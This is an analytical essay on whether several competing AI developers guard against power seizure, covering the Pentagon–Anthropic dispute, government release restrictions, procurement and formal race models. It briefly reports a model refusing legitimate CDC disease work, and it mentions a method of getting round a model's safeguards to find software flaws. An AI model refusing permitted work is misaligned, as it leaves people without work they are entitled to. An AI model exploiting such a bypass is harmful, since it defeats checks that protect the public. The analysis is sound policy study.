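None of this works if the rival keeps its best AI to itself. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, whereas a sole project loses no customers by withholding them.

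That pressure is weakest for the capabilities that someone plotting to seize power would most want. Companies have good reasons not to sell superhuman hacking or weapons design to the public, since terrorists would buy them too. Forethought proposes giving trusted outsiders, such as auditors and several branches of government, access to many dangerous capabilities or at least oversight of their use, but a company has little commercial reason to arrange that. Once AI speeds up research, even a few months between a company's first use of a model and its release would leave customers far behind.

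Rivals also give dissenting staff somewhere to go, where colleagues can understand a technical accusation and the employer isn't afraid of the accused. Anthropic began when dissenting staff left OpenAI. But staff can also threaten to leave in order to protect their boss. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and within days he did. In any case, the threat will weaken as AI takes over the research, because a chief executive has little to fear from losing engineers he no longer needs. Customers who can switch to a competitor keep some influence as long as the company needs their money.

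### What if the rivals collude?

Two companies that ought to check each other might plot a coup together instead. Forethought observes that after a successful coup, whoever controls the AI can replace even their closest human allies, which suggests that a joint coup would be hard to arrange. An executive invited to join would have to trust the plotter not to discard him afterwards, and could instead expose the plot and become the government's favourite supplier.

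Having more projects should make it less likely that every rival would join a plot to seize power. If each rival has a 10% chance of joining, independently of the others, a plotter with one rival has a 10% chance of facing no opposition, and a plotter with three rivals has a 0.1% chance. The assumption of independence is shaky, though, because executives who share the same investors, or the same fear that a foreign government is about to win, might all join for the same reason.

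Rival projects are more likely to collude by keeping quiet about each other than by staging a joint coup, and keeping quiet requires no trust. Companies that all have embarrassing secrets may prefer not to start exposing one another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern may be genuine, but the same control could hide misconduct. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies testing each other could end up exchanging certificates that keep smaller competitors out and do little for safety. A developer outside the leading group has less reason to be discreet, which is an argument for having more than two projects.

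### A head of state who commands every project

All these checks depend on the projects being able to act separately. Suppose a president, citing a foreign threat, orders every developer in the country to give his office its unrestricted models, stop selling them to anyone else and keep the order secret. The president then has exclusive access to the models, even though the companies haven't merged. Experts at rival companies are bound by the same secrecy, the courts and the legislature can't buy comparable AI, and an engineer who resigns can only join another company under the same orders.

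Having several projects would still slow down a president trying to seize power. He would need executives and engineers at several companies to comply, and any of them might leak the order or challenge it in court. Forethought also argued in a 2024 note that a government would probably work less closely with each of several companies than with a single project, because its attention is limited and there is only one president. Both obstacles would shrink if obedient AI ran the companies. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models for several weeks. That is only partial evidence of what a government could do, because an order to help a president stay in power illegally would meet much more resistance.

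In another Forethought scenario, a head of state first centralises AI development, then uses his AI to win landslide elections and prosecute his opponents selectively. He stages a cyberattack, blames it on another country and takes emergency powers. If independent projects still existed, opposition parties could hire AI strategists as good as his, and a newspaper could use a rival's AI to trace the attack. But they would have to act before he took command of the projects.

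After that, his opponents would have to rely on foreign projects or open-weight models. The president can't command a foreign project, but few American legislators would trust a Chinese company's AI to inspect American drones, and the Chinese government might try to exploit a divided America. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are hard to confiscate. They would let the president's opponents keep working, but with AI several months behind his and without his computing power.

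## Who gains bargaining power when there are several suppliers?

A president who wants AI for something abusive can start by asking a company for it in a contract, rather than by commandeering the company. Whether the company can afford to refuse depends partly on who else is selling.

### A bargain worth 100

An *outside option* is what one side of a negotiation can get if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose a contract between a ministry and an AI company would create value worth 100, and each side gets its outside option plus half of the value left over. If the company is the only supplier and neither side has an alternative, each gets 50. If a rival then offers the ministry something worth 80, the contract adds only 20 to what the ministry could get elsewhere, so the company gets 10 and the ministry gets 90.

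In general, the company gets (100 + s − b)/2, where s is the company's outside option and b is the ministry's. The formula also covers two complications that matter in practice.

| Situation | Ministry's outside option | Company's outside option | Ministry gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival worth 80 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Rival worth 80, but switching costs 30 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
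| Rival worth 80, and the ministry can inflict a loss of 30 | 80 | −30 | 105 | −5 |

In the last row, the company accepts a deal that leaves it 5 worse off than if it had never met the ministry, because refusing would leave it 30 worse off.

Economists also use a model in which an alternative matters only if it is better than what the buyer would have got without it. The ministry would then get 80 and the company 20, and a rival worth less than 50 would not change the split. In either model, a developer far behind the frontier gives buyers little leverage.

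Business customers usually find it hard to switch suppliers. A bank that has built its customer service on one company's model must test everything again before it can leave, so its supplier can charge more. Members of the public don't negotiate, but they can cancel a subscription in minutes, which gives companies a reason to keep their terms tolerable.

The public also has a stake in government AI contracts, because a rival supplier strengthens the government in ways that can help or harm citizens. If a company threatened to switch off a ministry's AI unless the government dropped an investigation, having another supplier would help the government refuse. But if the government wanted to use the AI to spy on citizens, a rival would make it easier to replace a company that objected.

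Adding suppliers makes it easier for the government to get an abusive request carried out, because it needs only one company to comply. If each company independently has a 50% chance of refusing, a sole supplier blocks the request half the time, but three suppliers all refuse only one time in eight.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this in early 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed many uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual,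 and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers did not have such AI in mind when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

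On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and that vendors would never hold a veto over it. He was appealing to his outside option, and he then threatened to make Anthropic's worse. If Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

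Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law covered only contractors' work for the Pentagon, and that no punishment would change its position.

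Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since a buyer with equally good alternatives doesn't need to force anyone to sell. He had also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and after the ban his department kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". The other vendors were probably worth less to the Pentagon than he implied, which would explain why he also relied on punishment.

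Courts have since disagreed about the punishment, but not about the Pentagon's right to buy from other vendors. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that Anthropic had no back door into the military's copies of Claude, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. That case involved a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk in that supply chain.

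Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that a lawyer arguing against the designation told the appeal hearing that a government dissatisfied with a model can simply not buy it. Anyone who wants companies to be able to refuse the government should want its response to stop there. A company can survive losing one contract to a rival, but few will refuse a second time if refusing also loses them civilian customers.

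### What the rival suppliers did

On 27 February Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The same day OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to those rules can't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through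 data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI considers these protections stronger than Anthropic's, which is reasonable with respect to enforcement, since Anthropic's limits existed only in writing. But within a day of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had a supplier whose contract defers to the government's own rules on weapons.

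OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of its competitor Anthropic, and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms. That might have helped Anthropic return, but on terms that OpenAI had negotiated.

Staff at the rival companies tried to take away the Pentagon's outside option by signing a letter that urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The signatories accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). If every supplier had refused, the Pentagon would have returned to the position in the first row of the table.

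By March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal. None of this stopped OpenAI from signing. Staff pressure may have contributed to the wording OpenAI added on 2 March, but the company said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

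### When the government can stop every supplier

A government can also give orders to the companies it buys from, and having rivals does not protect a company from those orders. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in America and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could ensure compliance only by switching both models off for everyone.

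The order did not specify the government's concern. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards to find flaws in software. It replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. If so, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers, who could get it from a competitor.

Competitors also made the order less politically risky for the government, because many of Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, switching off its best models would have left every bank and hospital that used them with nothing comparable, and the government would have faced an outcry. Anthropic, meanwhile, risked losing customers to its rivals for good. It restored access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,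 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the partners' participation "has been shared with the government" and objected to making such a process the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one, a stricter arrangement than OpenAI had described. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

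Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, thinks Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI. The timing only partly supports this. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. But OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions, and by then it had seen what the government could do to a company's best product.

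Conner calls the result *de facto licensing*. No statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June expressly states that it creates no such requirement. In practice, however, the administration has decided when leading models may be released and who may have them first. Its "voluntary framework" for doing so was still secret in October. That month, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

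Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. In the bargain above, withholding approval cuts the company's income from its new model to zero. Rivals make the delay more damaging, because customers who would have to wait for a monopolist's new model may leave a company that has three competitors.

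An administration could also use the process to favour some companies or campaigns over others. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor in which his family has invested, or who gives his own party's campaign early access. He accepts that the June order may have been legitimate. Anthropic, too, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. A published standard and a right of appeal to a court would make it harder for officials to trade approval for favours.

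### Buying critical AI from several providers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems, especially military ones, from several independent providers. An air force could divide its drones between two companies' AI, so that neither company could ground or misdirect the whole fleet. Some tasks, such as checking whether orders are legal, are hard to divide. The air force could have both systems check every order and send any disagreement to an officer. It could also give a third company a small amount of work to keep it ready to replace either of the others.

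Contractors that share an underlying model don't count as separate providers, and neither do manufacturers that design their drones with the same AI. An air force might not know that its contractors share a model, since defence contractors already sell the American government products that incorporate Claude or were built with its help.

A replacement also has to be ready in advance. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work took 18 months, according to the district court, while the Pentagon gave itself at most 180 days to remove Claude. If no other company had been cleared, and vetting the next one had taken as long, the Pentagon would have gone about a year without this kind of AI for top-secret work.

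Keeping several suppliers ready is expensive because their models are not interchangeable. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests because the model's safeguards interfered with legitimate work on disease. Anthropic had to help adapt it. A government with three suppliers has to find and fix such problems three times, and again with every major update. Some products can't replace others at all. For example, a drone that had lost its connection couldn't use OpenAI's cloud service.

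Each additional supplier also adds people with security clearances and computers that a spy could break into. If each supplier independently had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach among three suppliers would be about 14%. Dividing the work limits the damage from a breach if each company sees only the secrets it needs. If all three hold the same war plans, a spy could steal them by breaching any one of the companies.

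Buying from several providers gives the government more bargaining power for abusive requests as well as legitimate ones. Forethought proposes writing limits into the contracts, including a ban on helping with coups, and enforcing some of them technically so that no single official can remove them. If every military AI contract had to contain the same limits, a president could still change suppliers over price or quality, but not to find one willing to drop the limits. In January 2026, Hegseth used a uniform clause for the opposite purpose when he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". To protect a company that refuses abusive requests, the clause would have to be set by Congress rather than the department buying the AI.

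## Do more competitors mean more racing and less safety work?

Each AI company that a government could switch to is also a rival that other developers have to outpace. In most formal models of AI races, additional competitors speed up development and make a catastrophe more likely, though two of the models have exceptions. There is little direct evidence, because researchers can't observe how the same industry would have developed with fewer companies.

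### How rivals make one another less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed a simple model that researchers still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

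A team with weaker engineers can therefore still win by taking fewer precautions, and µ measures how hard that is. If µ is 2, the best possible team leads the worst by only twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, it leads by ten times that gain, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders would have scored high, given their fears about DeepMind. A project founded out of such distrust adds a team to the race and probably raises the average enmity.

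The model's predictions come from its Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

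With n teams, the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. Each team is less careful when there are more teams because it is less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to cause the disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the capability gap between the best two, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The runner-up can match the leader by choosing a safety level Δ lower. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, the runner-up's expected payoff is s − Δ if it wins that way and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose before the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.9 allows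 a safety level of 0.9 and a 10% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.3 means a 70% chance.

This result is awkward for pluralism, which is meant to keep the gaps between teams small. Adding teams also narrows the average gap between the best two, from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five.

More teams reduce the risk under one set of conditions. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/n, where n is the number of teams, so adding teams still makes each one less careful. But the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and a very capable team has less need of shortcuts. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

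| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In the middle row, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already below 2.5%. This exception should therefore not much reassure anyone who thinks the danger is large. It also requires developers to know little about one another, but they can test each other's released models.

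Lower enmity reduces the risk more reliably. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 while µ is 2 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk falls from 42% to 23% for two teams and from 67% to 45% for five. Five teams with enmity of 0.5 therefore face about the same risk as two with enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, but a merger would also remove an independent project.

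The model is very simple. Each team chooses its precautions only once, the first AI determines the whole outcome, and a losing team can't cause a disaster however careless it is.

### How long will a racing project wait?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that lasts months or years, covering the takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each project divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so a project only chooses how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

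Safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's main scenario, a year's worth of this knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, so a slower takeoff is usually safer, although it also means spending longer with dangerous AI. A catastrophe at any one project destroys the value of every project.

Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. V, the value of a month, is the amount by which H falls if every project takes one month longer. If V is 8.3%, or 0.083, an extra month lowers H from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

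The other symbols describe why a project would rather not wait:

- N is the number of projects.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
- Π is the prize for becoming the market leader, and B is what every surviving project is worth without it. Gan makes Π three times B.
- π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB).
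- κ is how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a project's odds against a rival by e^κ. With Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies them by about 2.5.

Suppose that all the projects are level and one considers finishing a month earlier. Its own systems account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so it adds only V/N to the danger. It gains r by getting its payoff sooner. It also improves its chance of winning the prize by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by the prize, and dividing by what the project can expect to be worth, Π/N + B, gives a further gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. The project stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains:

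V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Gan calls the right-hand side the *racing hurdle*. A project accepts another month of delay only if V is at least that high. With three projects, π is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

If one rule set the same speed for everyone, the projects would together take the whole hazard into account, and one of them would win the prize however slowly they all went. Their hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%. They would take 69 months and run a 6% risk of catastrophe. Without such a rule, the results depend on the number of projects.

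| Projects | Nr (% a month) | κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three projects is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three projects would put half their computing power into research. Only the differences between that row and the others are results. Adding a third project raises the risk by 22 percentage points, and adding a fourth raises it by 6. Adding a fifth doesn't change the risk, because the projects have no more computing power to move into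 research.

If these differences are roughly right, removing one project from an industry with four or five racing projects would help little. Going from three to two would help a great deal, but two projects could easily become one.

### What else changes the result?

The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many projects there are, so each of four projects causes a quarter of it. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but a real project doesn't become safer because another one opens. Gan therefore also tries a fixed hazard for each project, equal to a third of the original total. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, or 7.5% for two projects, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With more than three projects, each races slightly less hard because the prize is a smaller part of what it has at stake. The total risk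 still rises with every project from the first to the fifth, because each adds its own danger.

The prize for speed matters at least as much as the number of competitors. If a head start counted for half as much, three projects would take 29.4 months and run a 49% risk, slightly better than two projects at the original value. If speed earned no prize, three projects would take 55 months and run a 12% risk. If each project bore all the losses from the hazard it caused but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

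A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a better model released later. Easy switching also gives customers such as banks and ministries more bargaining power. Rules that made switching easier could therefore preserve some benefits of having several independent projects while reducing the pressure to race.

Requiring more safety work has a limited effect on the risk from racing, because a project has less reason to go slowly when its work becomes safer. If three racing projects each had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

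Gan calls the inputs illustrative and tests several others. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, so racing would still add about 21 percentage points. Each project in the model also picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff, so the model provides little evidence about projects that change their behaviour as the race develops.

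A more basic limit for judging pluralism is that Gan's model doesn't count domination as a harm. The winner gets the prize, the losers keep B, and nobody uses the winning AI to overpower a rival or a government. The model can therefore be used to estimate the harm extra projects do by increasing racing, but not their value as a safeguard.

Gan's figures can still show how large the benefit of a third project would have to be. In those figures, the world avoids a catastrophe 47% of the time with two projects and 25% with three. Suppose that domination is as bad as a catastrophe and that a third project would always prevent it. The third project would be worth having only if, without it, domination would follow in nearly half the cases in which two projects had avoided a catastrophe. With less pessimistic inputs, this threshold would be lower.

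*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts expected competitive races and the centralisation of power to be among the five risks that would do the most severe harm within five years. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive races at 16.6% if nothing changed. With practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including centralisation of power but not competitive races. This suggests they thought racing would be easier to reduce than centralisation. These are opinions, however, and the survey's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion.

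### Why race for something with a negative expected value?

In Gan's model, firms take the extra computing power for research away from customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that they take it away from safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

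They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well join and hope to win.

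An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner of the race would gain 80 if there is no catastrophe. Two firms are already racing, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. A third firm can expect −50 if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 60%, and the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning 80 in the remaining 40% of cases, so it can expect about −49. Joining is slightly better for the firm, although all three would prefer that nobody raced, since even a firm certain to win the three-way race could expect only −28.

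This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on technology that might cause it. They may be sincere about the danger and still be right that quitting the race on their own would do them no good. Bueno de Mesquita draws a similar conclusion about their calls for regulation, which would relieve all of them of the pressure to hurry.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Past a critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore consider limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government that subsidised computing power for a sixth and seventh project to protect pluralism would be doing nearly the opposite.

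The effect of an extra competitor also depends on its goals. In the same model, a public project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious. The number of projects can therefore be a misleading guide to how much racing there will be, since another company that hopes to win the whole market adds to the race, but one that is content to come second may slow it down.

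The models differ on whether fear of catastrophe leads developers to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't. The risk lowers every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and even the prospect of a worse catastrophe slows nobody down. In Gan's model, a project does wait if waiting removes enough of the danger. The decision depends on whether a developer believes that its own delay makes the world safer. It has little reason to wait if it expects a rival to release equally dangerous AI a month later, but more if it could use the month to fix its own AI.

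### An experiment with two players

People may not behave as these models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

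The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, under the 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found when they looked further was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled when an opponent had just chosen it.

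The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The data are compatible with laggards taking more risks, but they don't establish it.

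Every race had two players, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of having more competitors. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. However, if companies imitate one another as these players did, adding rivals would make each company more likely to see a bad example. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of cutting corners, the chance that a project sees at least one rival do so is 20% with one rival and 59% with four.

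### Permission to match a careless rival

Companies have written this kind of imitation into their *safety frameworks*, documents that set out the safeguards they will have in place before their AI reaches certain levels of danger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's framework changed. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The only exception concerning competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

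The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a wider exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it would then also press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

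Anthropic went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. The policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Protection against the theft of model weights by governments, for instance, became an industry recommendation. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals had none. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

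That last condition resembles the equilibrium described by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when the runner-up is further behind. Pluralism would make a clear lead less common.

Anthropic's stated reason is competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Gan's model gives this argument some support, since in it a project that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Anthropic adds that such a situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what its rivals might do.

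The change to Anthropic's policy was smaller than it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz took the main point to be that Anthropic no longer has to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had already made the old promises conditional. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Competition was also not Anthropic's only reason for the revision. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

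Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Competition is supposed to protect the public from an ambitious chief executive, but it is also a reason Anthropic won't promise on its own to meet the full standard for controlling insiders.

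### Can companies compete to be safer?

Competition can also improve safety, an effect people in the industry call a *race to the top*. After Anthropic published its safety framework, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. These frameworks then helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A monopolist could also have written a framework, but it would have had no competitors to copy it, and legislators would have had less evidence that the whole industry could operate under such rules.

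The 2026 revision includes a promise of this kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this and hope other companies will copy it. They also fear that competitors will follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without adding the risk reports it introduced to compensate. The condition about cost is a large loophole, since the safeguards that matter most may be the ones that make a company fall behind its competitors.

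Whether companies compete on safety probably depends on who an accident would harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces encourage care over small risks and over accidents that harm a product's own users, but do too little to prevent catastrophes that harm other people. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends more insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that remedy. A bank will leave a supplier whose AI leaks its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for AI that is slightly less likely to help start a pandemic, because it would be no safer than the banks that didn't pay.

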